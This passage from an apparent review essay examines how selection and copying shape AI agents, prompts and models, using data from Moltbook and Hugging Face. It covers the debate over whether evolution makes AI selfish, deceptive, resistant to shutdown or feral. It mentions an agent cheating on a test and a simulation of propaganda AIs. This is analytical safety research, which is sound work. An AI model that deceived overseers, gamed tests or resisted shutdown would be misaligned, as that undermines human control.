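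Agents also copied wording from the page they were editing. For the fourth round of a test, some pages used "R4" and others "#4", and an agent usually followed the page. Agents that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time. For habits such as capital letters, they departed from the page more often. De Marzo and colleagues describe the probability of using form A as

P = μA + (1 − μA − μB)ρ

where ρ is the share of form A already visible, μA is the chance of writing A when only B is visible, and μB is the chance of the reverse.

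They conclude that whoever writes first can set the convention for everyone who arrives later, but their formula supports this only temporarily. The formula is a straight line, so it has no tipping point, unlike the S-shaped curve for opinions. In the long run, the share of A approaches μA / (μA + μB) from any starting point. If each generation of agents saw only the previous generation's text, an early lead would halve in about seven generations for names coined on the wiki and in about two for typographic habits. It would last longer on real pages, where old text stays visible. Most of the activity took place within one week, which may have been too short for the early leads to fade.

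The wiki is still the best evidence that norms pass between agents outside the laboratory, because the agents that started a convention were usually gone when later ones adopted it. However, agents on the same page were often working on the same task, which could make their wording similar without any copying. A shared task is a less convincing explanation for similar usernames and for terms the agents coined themselves.

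### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026. People can read it, but officially only agents can post, comment and vote. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,335 agents over the site's first month and concluded that upvotes strongly affect them. They calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60% for the most popular agents and fell to about 35% for less popular ones.

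These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. If an agent's most upvoted post were equally likely to be any of its n posts, the expected share of its posts that came after it would be (n − 1)/2n. That is 25% for an agent with two posts, 45% for one with ten, and almost 50% for one with hundreds. Less popular agents might therefore have low shares because they posted rarely. The 60% is higher than chance would give, but Moltbook's audience was largest in its first weeks, so the most upvoted posts may have tended to be early ones.

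Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of 9,214 agents moved away from their stated personas after their most upvoted post, as measured by how similar their posts were to the persona's description. This result has no baseline either, and similarity was already declining during agents' first week. Automated posts that create units of a crypto token could have produced much of the drift. They made up 57% of the dataset, with 356,389 on February 9 alone. An agent that started producing them would have drifted from its persona even if nobody had upvoted it.

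Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used baselines and reached the opposite conclusion. They divided each agent's posts into groups of ten and found that the next ten were no closer to a group's best-scoring posts than to its worst-scoring ones. Randomly shuffling the scores gave almost the same results. Agents' posts also did not become more similar to posts they had commented on than to random posts from the same day. Both findings held whether similarity was measured by meaning or by wording.

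The two studies are partly compatible, because upvotes could make agents post more without changing what they write about. Their findings on drift are harder to reconcile. Li and colleagues found little drift among agents with at least ten posts, and the least among the most active. Feng and colleagues included agents with only three posts, so an agent's average before or after its top post could come from a single post. The null result on votes is more convincing because of its baselines, although a measure of overall similarity could miss a narrow convention, such as a standard way of titling posts.

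MoltNet reports that 130 of 189 communities had at least one recurring type of post that a language model judged to be a clear norm. Agents complained about the token posts in 305 of the 886 posts that discussed them. By contrast, *Form Without Function*, by Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), found that posts covered nearly every topic in 92.5% of the communities analysed. In 85.6% of discussions, no comment received a reply, and only 3.3% of interactions between pairs of agents went both ways. These measures don't contradict MoltNet's, since a community can have several recurring types of post and no common topic. But a recurring type of post is not evidence that agents learned it from one another.

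Agents on Moltbook may share a habit because they all got it from the site itself, much as a change to a system prompt reaches every copy of an agent at once. Agents regularly download a checklist from the site's server and carry it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after changes to the site's instruction files. When new agents received strict limits on February 8, their average number of actions on the first day fell by 88%. After the largest community, "general", banned promoting cryptocurrency, such posts there fell by 83%, though part of this reflected an overall decline in posting. "General" held 63% of all posts and was the only community named in the instructions' examples. Optional advice, such as upvoting good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the checklist.

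Communities can also look alike because the same agents post in them. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with their Reddit counterparts. On Moltbook, 33.8% of authors posted in more than one of the five, versus 0.5% on Reddit. When the researchers kept only agents that posted in a single community, the Moltbook communities were at least as distinct in topic as the Reddit ones.

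Moltbook's active agents peaked at about 124,000 per week during the launch, then fell more than tenfold, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which tracked the site until October 6. By then, only a few tens of new agents became active each day, although the site still had about 10,000 new posts daily. Most research on Moltbook's norms covers only the first few weeks, when instructions were changing and token posts were flooding the site.

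It is also unclear how much of the activity came from independent agents. Goyal and colleagues cite a study by Ning Li that found only a minority of active agents were autonomous. According to De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, the security firm Wiz traced 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead found 106,916 linked X accounts, nearly all with only one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms.

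The two counts measure different things, since most registered agents never posted and one person can open many X accounts. Of the linked accounts, 71% had neither a profile picture nor a description, which we would expect if some people had opened accounts in bulk. Agents with the same owner may behave alike because they have the same instructions, and in these datasets that similarity would be easy to mistake for a norm spreading between them.

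## How strong and how fast selection is

Shared owners and famous names can make a trait common even if nothing favours the trait itself. To separate selection from such effects, researchers have to measure how many copies each variant leaves. They also have to measure how closely copies resemble their originals, which reveals both heredity and copying bias. They need the generation time to convert change per round of copying into change per day or year, and a neutral baseline to show how the population would change if nobody preferred any variant.

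The neutral condition in the arithmetic experiment was such a baseline, and Pilgrim and colleagues set its turnover at least as high as in the two markets. Matching turnover matters because each replacement adds another rewrite and another chance event. Nobody seems to have measured all four quantities together for deployed agents.

### Regressing copies on a trait

The simplest way to estimate selection is to regress the number of copies on a trait, as in the regression for the four flattering prompts. With real prompts, even this takes a lot of data. Suppose flattering prompts leave an average of 1.05 copies each and neutral ones leave 1, and the counts vary only as much as they would under independent random copying. It would take about 3,300 prompts of each kind for the difference to reach two standard errors.

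Real copy counts vary far more than that. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tuned models, so a single famous model can determine the slope in data like these.

The slope can also be large when the trait has no effect. Suppose a little-known company publishes two prompts with flattery scores of 0 and 1, and people copy each of them 10 times. A famous company publishes two prompts with scores of 2 and 3, and people copy each of those 100 times. A regression on all four gives 36 extra copies per point of flattery, but within each company people copy both prompts equally often, and the whole difference comes from the famous company's marketing.

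A stronger base model can mislead in the same way. If developers wrote the flattering prompts for a better model, users may copy them because the answers are better. Websites also often list the most-copied items first, so a prompt that gets a few early copies by luck then gets many more because people see it. Dividing each prompt's copies by the number of people who saw it would help, but few platforms publish that number. Older variants have also had longer to collect copies, so a fair comparison counts copies over the same length of time after release.

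Researchers can adjust for all of these, but doing so can also hide a real effect. If the famous company became famous through flattery, comparing prompts only within companies removes part of flattery's effect. Randomly assigning people to see one of two versions avoids this problem.

Bhandari and colleagues estimated something they call relative fitness, but it does not solve the problem. They adapted a formula for citations of scientific papers, in which the number of fine-tuned models t months after release is

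c(t) = e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1

Here μ sets how soon interest peaks, σ sets how long it lasts, and λ is the relative fitness. The function Φ rises from 0 to 1, so the count eventually reaches e^λ − 1, which is about 147 when λ is 5. The researchers infer λ from the counts themselves, so a high value means that people fine-tuned a model a lot but does not explain why. The fit failed for a minority of models, giving λ values of 100,000 or more, which would eventually mean more fine-tuned models than there are atoms in the universe. Bhandari and colleagues also found that the growth curves differed between companies, and conclude that a model's own qualities are not the only cause of its success.

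### Telling selection from drift

A variant can rise to the top of a chart by luck. Bentley, Lipo and colleagues (2007) showed this with a model in which people copy one another at random and occasionally invent something new. In the model, new ideas keep becoming highly popular by chance, and the list of favourites changes at a steady rate. That rate depends on the list's length and the amount of innovation, but not on population size. The researchers found similarly regular turnover in American music charts, first names and dog breeds. A monthly list of the most popular prompts would therefore keep changing even if users had no preferences.

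A pattern that random copying would produce does not prove that copying was random. The review *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* explains that other processes can produce the same distribution. Records of how shares change over time are more informative than a single snapshot.

Linguists have developed methods for such records. Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, studied 36 English verbs with competing past tenses, such as "smelt" and "smelled". They used the Wright–Fisher model, in which each of N uses in the next generation independently takes a given form with probability

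g = 1 / (1 + ((1 − x)/x)e^(−s))

Here x is the form's current share and s is the strength of selection. On average, selection multiplies the form's odds, x/(1 − x), by e^s per generation, which is close to 1 + s when s is small. The researchers found the values of N and s that make the recorded history most probable, then refitted the model with s fixed at zero. To test whether the better fit with selection could be due to chance, they simulated 1,000 histories without selection and counted how often allowing for selection improved the fit by at least as much.

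Ten of the 36 verbs showed fairly consistent signs of selection. Six were becoming more regular, and four, including "catch" and "quit", were becoming less regular. *Evolutionary forces in language change* (2016) had earlier found selection in six of the 36. For most of the verbs, about two centuries of records are not enough to rule out chance.

Whether researchers find selection can also depend on the length of the periods they use to group the data. For "hang", Guerrero Montero and colleagues found strong evidence of selection when they counted uses by decade, but none when they used periods of 20 or 40 years. Anyone who studies copies of prompts will also have to choose a period, such as a day, week or month, and should check that the result holds with a different one.

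Guerrero Montero and colleagues point out that the choice of generation time only sets the units of N and s, so a 5% advantage per week is the same as a 0.7% advantage per day. Estimates can be compared only if they use the same unit. For the ten verbs, s was between about 0.015 and 0.06. The unit is presumably a year, the finest interval in the data, since the estimates stay broadly similar when the periods get longer. The value for "smell" was 0.036 in two of the three groupings. If that is per year, a form would take about 250 years to go from 1% to 99% of uses. At 0.036 per day, it would take about eight months.

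Selection can also depend on popularity. Newberry and Plotkin (2021), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, estimated a separate growth rate for each level of popularity. American first names given to one baby in 10,000 grew by 1.4% a year, while those given to more than one in 100 declined by 1.6%. Biblical names did better than others at every level. These data rule out random copying, which earlier studies of the distribution of names could not do.

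Registrations of the rarest pedigree dog breeds grew by 16% a year, while those of the most common slowly fell. Newberry and Plotkin reproduced this pattern with simulated buyers who preferred newer breeds, by about 1% for each year of novelty. Even a precise measurement of selection may therefore not be enough to identify its cause. Selection among prompts could also favor novelty, or show the opposite pattern if platforms promote whatever is already popular. In either case, a new prompt's growth rate would be a poor predictor of its later success.

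### Copying bias in chains of language models

Researchers can measure copying bias alone by making sure that every text leaves the same number of copies. In a *transmission chain*, each participant receives a text from the previous one and passes on a new version, as in the children's game of telephone. Any consistent change must then come from the rewriting.

*Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a chain of 50 agents that passed a story from one to the next. The story often went through several agents unchanged and then changed abruptly. An average rate of change per copy would hide this pattern, and a short study could easily cover only a stretch with no change.

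Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran many more chains, 1,800 in all. They gave 20 human-written texts to six language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, with instructions to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of text, model and instruction, and tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were.

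They looked for *attractors*, values towards which texts move from different starting points. To find one, they regressed a property's final value on its initial value. If the line has intercept a and slope b, the attractor is at a/(1 − b), and its strength is 1 − b. For example, if positivity at the end of a 50-step chain equals 0.3 plus 0.4 times its initial value, the attractor is at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.6. A text that starts at 0.9 would reach 0.66 after 50 steps and about 0.56 after 100. The slope b also measures heredity over the whole chain, so when an attractor is strong, little of the original difference between texts survives.

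Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so copying bias had a stronger effect when instructions were looser. Some biases differed between models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. The prompts in a population could therefore get longer or shorter depending on which model people use to edit them, even if users have no preference about length.

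The result of a single step often predicted the result of the whole chain poorly. When the models took inspiration from texts, Mistral 7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. Perez and colleagues found an attractor in every case, but the weak ones may partly be noise, because errors in measuring the initial text also push the slope below 1. The models are also old by now, and newer ones may have different biases.

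These biases can matter even when they are small at each step. If the pull is the same at every step, a slope of 0.4 over 50 steps means that each rewriting closes about 2% of the remaining distance to the attractor. Selection can keep a population away from the attractor. For example, if editors tend towards a flattery score of 1 and move each prompt 20% of the way there, while selection raises the average by 0.1 points per round, the average settles at 1.4. Each round, selection raises it to 1.5 and editing brings it back to 1.4. If editors moved prompts halfway each time, it would settle at 1.1. Exact copying has no such pull, and about half of the skill files on GitHub are exact copies of another file.

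### When models train on their own output

Copying bias also arises when a model's output becomes training data. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* with two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. Because they used a fresh copy each time, changes could pass from one generation to the next only through the text.

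Rare grammatical constructions disappeared first. In LLaMA-2's output, the rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of their original diversity by the tenth generation, a loss of about 11% per generation, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Verbs also became more regular; for example, "wrung" became "wringed". The regular share of English verb forms rose from 62% to 87%, and the odds of a regular form grew by about 15% per generation. Someone who saw only these shares could mistake the change for selection with a coefficient of 0.15, but nobody had chosen regular verbs.

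The starting text made little difference by the tenth generation. The researchers measured how systematically sentence structure reflected meaning, with higher scores for more systematic text. One set of runs started from ordinary text, which scored 0.41, and another from artificially regular text, which scored 0.52. Both scores rose to 0.47 and 0.54 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 and 0.33 by the tenth. The gap between them shrank by roughly 16% per generation. A company that stopped measuring after three generations would have concluded that training on model output was making the language more systematic.

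Guo and colleagues then tested whether selection could prevent the decline. In one condition, they kept the 70% of passages that another model scored highest on question answering, consistency and ease of summarising. In another, they kept a random 70%. The final score was 0.31 with no removal, 0.33 with random removal and 0.48 with the quality filter. Random removal is a good neutral baseline because it discards just as much text, so the quality filter's benefit must come from which passages remain.

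If the quality scores follow a bell curve, keeping the top 70% raises their average by about half a standard deviation, which is strong selection. It still did not remove the bias towards regular verbs. Their share rose to 71%, and their odds grew by about 4% per generation instead of 15%.

These rates probably overstate what happens in commercial training. Each generation here learned only from the previous generation's text, whereas companies can keep older human writing in their training data. Guo and colleagues cite research in which adding new data to the old data, instead of replacing the old data, prevented collapse. Each commercial generation also requires training and releasing a model, which takes much longer than editing a prompt.

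### Drift and publication as a filter

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) separates the effects of chance and selection mathematically. It uses *n-gram models*, which predict each word from the n − 1 words before it. These are far simpler than language models, but their long-run behaviour can be worked out exactly. In each generation, a model learns from a shared body of text and writes new text that replaces part of it.

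The first theorem describes what happens when nobody filters the new text. In the simplest case, the model learns only how common each word is, and the process is the Wright–Fisher drift described earlier. A word with share μ has a (1 − μ)^M chance of being missing from a new batch of M words. For a word that occurs once in 100,000, the chance is about 30% in a batch of 120,000 words. If the batch replaces the whole text, a missing word is gone for good. If it replaces only a tenth, the word survives in the rest, and the variance of the random changes in its share is a hundred times smaller.

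In an unlimited body of text, nothing disappears by chance. The theorem shows that a continuum of word patterns is then stable, so unfiltered reuse does not lead to any particular style. This differs from the transmission chains, where texts moved towards the model's own preferences. The n-gram models have no preferences and only reproduce the frequencies in the text.

The second theorem lets models look several words ahead before choosing the next one, and adds a publication rule that decides what enters the shared text. Under what Riis calls *descriptive* publication, models publish whatever they generate. The text then settles into a state in which looking ahead brings no benefit, because a model without that ability would write the same things. Under *normative* publication, the rule rewards quality, correctness or novelty, and patterns too long for the simple model to capture can persist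 indefinitely.

The second half of this theorem covers only rules whose standard demands structure that the short-memory model cannot produce, so some of that structure has to survive. The theorem adds an upper limit on how much can survive, which grows with how far ahead models look. "Normative" does not mean good, since a rule that rewarded engaging text could preserve elaborate patterns of flattery. Riis notes that filters for code and proofs can check for success directly, while those for ordinary prose may reinforce what editors and readers already like.

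According to the third theorem, a model trained to predict the next word will learn the distribution left by the filter, as closely as its design allows. Selection among published texts can therefore affect the weights of later models. In the experiment with random and quality filters, only a filter with its own standard preserved structure, which is consistent with the theory. A test suite is such a filter for a population of prompts. A list of the most-copied prompts mostly reflects earlier copying, so luck has more influence on which prompts survive.

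### Nearly two million models on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest record of inheritance among AI systems. They treated a model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA, and compared parent models with their children. Some family trees are nearly 40 generations deep. Related models are less similar the further apart they are in the tree, so these traits are inherited to some degree.

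Licences are a clear example. Among 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, 15% had different licences, and the changes mostly went in one direction. The researchers looked for the ordering of the 20 most common licences that best matched the changes. It runs broadly from commercial and restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to permissive ones, and 84% of changes followed it. This means that in each generation roughly 13% of models moved forward along the ordering and 2% moved back. An ordering chosen to fit the data would match more than half of the changes even if they were random, but 84% is too high to be explained that way.

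Some developers who relaxed a licence may have broken the original terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that social and market pressure for openness outweighs the fear of legal action. They also suggest that demand for English-language products drove the shift from many languages towards English, and that pressure to save effort led to shorter documentation.

These pressures may be real, but comparing parent models with their children measures the transmission term of the Price equation, not the selection term. Licences would tend to loosen from parent to child even if every model had the same number of children. To detect selection, researchers would have to test whether models with permissive licences leave more descendants than models with restrictive ones.

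The two terms can have opposite signs, and something like this may be happening with licences. Developers who copy a model tend to give the child a looser licence than the parent. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with open-use licences has declined, mainly in favour of licences that restrict acceptable uses. This is only suggestive, because downloads don't measure how many descendants a model has. The restrictive licences may also be hitchhiking, spreading because they come with models that people want for other reasons.

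The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves. Selection produces such curves, but so does any fashion that spreads until it runs out of new adopters. The records include only the family relationships that developers reported, and changes to the website can alter what developers report. Labels also don't describe how a model behaves.

The same data could support a better test. Researchers could compare pairs of models fine-tuned from the same parent, so the strength of the base model could not explain why one has more descendants than the other. They could match the pairs by publisher and release date, run both models on the same questions, and check whether the more flattering one has more descendants. This test would miss fine-tuned models that people use heavily but never modify, so downloads would need a separate analysis.

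### Rates of change in human culture

Human culture gives a sense of scale, although the available rates mostly measure change from any cause, not just selection. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as arrowhead length and pot thickness, with 503 rates for the bodies of animals. Over one year, the typical change was 2.2% for artefacts and 1.4% for animals. Over 1,000 years, it was 42% for artefacts and 6% for animals.

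The 42% is surprisingly small, because artefacts that grew by 2.2% every year for 1,000 years would end up billions of times larger. Traits reverse direction or reach practical limits, so rates measured over short periods are higher than rates measured over long ones. In Perreault's fitted model, a period ten times as long brings only about 2.5 times as much change in an artefact, on a logarithmic scale. Measurements of AI agents cover weeks or months, and extrapolating them to years would probably overstate the change too. For example, documentation on Hugging Face halves between parent and child, which is a bigger change than the typical artefact underwent in 1,000 years, but it cannot keep halving for many generations.

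Modern culture may change no faster than some animals do. In 2020, Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues compared rates of change in 17,094 hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels and 170,577 medical articles with those in well-studied animals, including Darwin's finches. Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* reports that the rates were generally similar. Leroi's explanation is that people like what is familiar. Guitar rock becomes popular when listeners have not heard it for a while, then loses its appeal when there is too much of it, so frequent shifts produce little lasting change.

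This seems to conflict with Perreault's finding that culture evolves faster than organisms. Lambert and colleagues attribute the difference to methods and to their choice of animals, which were species that biologists had studied hoping to see evolution happen. They also accept that some technologies may evolve faster than organisms. For AI, the two studies together suggest that rapid copying does not necessarily bring rapid lasting change, particularly if users tire of a style once it is everywhere.

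### Strengths and generation times compared

All the measured strengths of selection in the table below come from human culture. For AI, either researchers or companies set the strength, or nobody has measured it. If selection among prompts were only as strong per round as selection among English verbs, it could still work hundreds of times faster, because developers can revise a prompt every day. But a new release counts as a round of selection only if somebody chooses between versions, and most releases of coding agents leave the instructions unchanged.

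| Setting | One generation | Strength of selection | Measured, assumed or imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English past tenses, Guerrero Montero and colleagues | Presumably a year | s of about 0.015 to 0.06 in ten of 36 verbs | Measured |
| American first names, Newberry and Plotkin | A year | +1.4% for rare names, −1.6% for the commonest | Measured |
| Dog breeds, Newberry and Plotkin | A year | Up to +16% for the rarest breeds | Measured |
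| Arithmetic markets, Pilgrim and colleagues | About 10 rounds (token market) or 27 (accuracy market) to replace 20 agents | Bankrupt agents replaced by altered copies of the top five | Imposed by the researchers |
| Imitation of other users' assistants, Willis and colleagues | One comparison with another user | β = 1, equivalent to s of about 0.16 for free-riding in large groups | Assumed |
| Rewriting chains, Perez and colleagues | One rewriting | None | Imposed by the researchers |
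| Training on model output, Guo and colleagues | One round of fine-tuning | None, random 70% kept, or best 70% kept | Imposed by the researchers |
| Unfiltered reuse of text, Riis | One new batch of text | None | Assumed |
| Meta's social chatbots | About a month between versions | Engagement test against the previous version | Imposed by the company; effect on other traits unknown |
| OpenCode's system prompt | At least eleven hours | Unknown | Not measured |
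| Models on Hugging Face, Laufer and colleagues | From a model's release to its child's | Unknown | Not measured |

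## Who controls copying, and why it matters

In most of the cases so far, people chose which variants to copy or wrote the rule for choosing them. In Tierra, however, the programs copied themselves. Hendrycks argues that competition will make AI agents selfish even if companies and governments initially choose which ones to copy. Critics answer that breeding has mostly made animals tamer, and that AI will turn selfish through evolution only if it reproduces without supervision.

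### From competition to selfish agents

Hendrycks starts with competition between companies and between governments. They give work to AI agents because agents are cheaper than people, and at first they check the results carefully. After months or years without needing to correct anything, they drop the checks to save money. They also give the agents vaguer goals and more access, including to bank accounts. Organisations that are more cautious fall behind their competitors.

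The next premise is that natural selection will act on these agents. Buyers need different agents, so agents will vary. New agents will resemble old ones, because even a company that trains a model from scratch reuses earlier designs, data and training environments. Some agents will spread more than others, for reasons that may have little to do with people's interests. An agent with the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it does better whenever breaking the law is advantageous. An agent that only seems useful may sell as well as a useful one. A company will hesitate to remove an agent that its daily operations depend on.

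Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Selfish agents would weaken human control, which would give natural selection even more influence over which agents spread. Hendrycks (2024) later condensed the argument into three steps in a set of slides, where he describes some misalignment as inevitable under natural selection.

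The premise about selection is sound, since people already copy some prompts and skills far more than others. The inference from selection to selfishness is weaker, because this definition makes anything that spreads its own information well at least partly selfish, including a translation tool that people copy because it translates accurately. We should worry about variants that spread at other people's expense, and we can't tell from Lewontin's conditions whether the variants that spread will be the ones that do this.

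Hendrycks's historical evidence has a similar gap, because it shows that AI systems became less transparent but not that they became more selfish. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself to play better chess in a way that is much harder to follow, and large language models acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted. At each step, competition for performance outweighed transparency.

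The economist Tyler Cowen complained that the argument lacked a model. In December 2024, David Bossens, Shanshan Feng and Yew-Soon Ong published a simulation, *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs: Does Evolution Favour AI over Humans?* Simulated humans and AIs exchange messages in a social network, influence one another's beliefs and evolve new messaging strategies. When the AIs could send messages faster, evolve faster and had more weight in the recommendation algorithm, they received 80% to 95% of the views. AIs designed for propaganda typically brought half of the humans to extreme beliefs, and up to 85% when agents trusted only a few channels.

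This only partly answers Cowen's complaint. The researchers gave the AIs their advantages and designed some of them as propagandists. The simulation therefore estimates how much such advantages matter, but doesn't test whether selection would produce them. Harris comes closer to answering the complaint, with a model in which selection itself can raise deception to its maximum.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

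In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 proposal to place evolving populations in a *Darwinian space*. Each dimension of the space is one way a population can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection. The table compares the textbook case with the copying of prompts and skills on some of the dimensions Boudry and Friederich discuss.

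| Dimension | Textbook case | Prompts and skills |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High but imperfect | Often exact, sometimes a complete rewrite |
| New variants | Small, undirected changes | Mostly deliberate edits |
| Parents | One or a few | One for a fork, many for some system prompts |
| Reason for success | The variant's own traits | Its traits, a famous name or luck |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, users and sometimes agents |

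Boudry and Friederich consider the last dimension the most important, and the token market supports their view. Its new prompts came from undirected rewriting and each had one parent, so it was close to the textbook case in most other respects. But the researchers' payment rule set the direction of change.

Boudry and Friederich also accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection, saying it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that both kinds satisfy Lewontin's conditions. But they argue that the evidence that evolution produces selfish creatures comes mainly from selection that nobody directs, so it does not carry over to cases where people do the selecting.

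### Domestication

They think domestication is a better comparison for AI than life in the wild. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats qualify only in part, because most of them choose their own mates. By this standard, AI is thoroughly domesticated, since people decide which systems to develop, release and retire.

Domestication can reverse what selection favours. Owners often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient. Those breeds meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as any wild animal. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction.

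A company in a competitive market has less freedom than a dog breeder, but Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies competed. Airlines had to satisfy regulators, courts and passengers who cared about safety. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

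This comparison works best for failures that everyone can see and trace to a company. Plane crashes meet both conditions, but an AI's flattery and arithmetic errors often don't. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences. AI has many more uses than a reactor, so regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and its developers understand it less well than engineers understand aircraft. They don't expect either difference to produce selfish AI, and they note that breeders managed for centuries without knowing any genetics.

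An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so hiding can't explain how the selfishness evolved. A Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without developers managing to select against it.

A small calculation shows how demanding that requirement is. Suppose deceptive variants leave 5% more copies than honest ones, but testers catch and remove a fraction d of them in each generation. Deception spreads only if 1.05(1 − d) is greater than 1, so catching one deceptive variant in twenty is enough to stop it. If the advantage were 50%, testers would have to catch at least one in three. This supports Boudry and Friederich as long as somebody is testing for the trait. If nobody is, d is zero and any advantage is enough for the trait to spread. A trait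 can go untested even if no agent tries to hide it. For example, OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it launched HH.

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance would not hold if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. They would then expect selfishness and resistance to shutdown to evolve, and they agree with Hendrycks that this could gravely endanger human societies. They call this *going feral*, a term for domesticated animals returning to the wild. They add that very intelligent systems might instead plan their own evolution, in which case selection would still not be blind.

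### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS*. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish a *breeder scenario*, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an *ecosystem scenario*, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even when the replicators are very simple.

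The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of rabies, a virus that has no intelligence but has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. Müller and his co-authors therefore think evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. They also argue that efficient self-replicators would eventually divert resources that people need, because AI and people use many of the same ones.

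Some researchers think developers could lose control of AI even if they choose which systems get copied, as breeders choose which animals and plants reproduce. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait made the organism harder to manage. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may make it better at deceiving people and escaping their control.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people have selected chess programs for cognitive ability for decades without making them any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves. In a paper with Friederich, Boudry describes the goals of such programs as narrow and short-sighted, and says developers will have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation. Chess programs are therefore weak evidence about whether agents that can use a command line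 and send money will stay controllable.

The two sides also disagree about how close current research is to an ecosystem. Müller and his co-authors see the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, as a step towards one. Boudry objects that an agent's success depends on two sets of coding tasks that people chose. That makes it a breeder scenario, though one agent still found a way to cheat on a test.

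They disagree most about open models and shared prompts. These are easy to copy, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence what spreads. Müller and his co-authors say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". They add that selection acts at several stages. A developer may select a system for docility, but a platform may later select the same system for engagement or for its ability to get past filters.

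### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry published a version of this response in Quillette in May, titled *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and a shorter version in *PNAS* in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied in *PNAS* with *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They call for precaution because the worst outcome that experts consider possible is the collapse of human society. They also argue that breeding could fail, because developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and behavioural tests will miss rare catastrophic failures.

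The arithmetic supports them. A variant that fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses has a 99% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. If people then use it a million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day. Selection on test results would hardly distinguish it from a variant that never fails. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts this point and agrees that it carries some risk, but observes that animal breeders had the same problem until recently. He is less persuaded by the appeal to precaution, because avoiding a technology can also do harm. He blames precaution for tens of thousands of deaths from the air pollution of fossil fuels that nuclear power could have replaced.

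Boudry also denies that current language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth with misleading wing patterns knows nothing about deception, but its genes become more or less common depending on whether the patterns deceive. He calls this feedback a "locus of interest" and says a deployed model lacks one because how well it deceives people has no effect on its future copies.

That may be true of many deceptive answers in laboratory tests, but it isn't true of deployed AI in general. When users return more often to one version of a chatbot, the company may keep that version, and when they like what a prompt does, they may pass it on. If flattery or a false claim contributes to either decision, its survival depends on whether it works. A line in a prompt can therefore have an "interest" in the same limited sense as a gene. Boudry would probably answer that such language adds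 nothing when people do the selecting. He and Friederich make this point about cocker spaniels, whose genes we could describe as manipulating breeders with floppy ears. This is a fair objection to the metaphor, but users' responses still affect which chatbot versions and prompts get copied.

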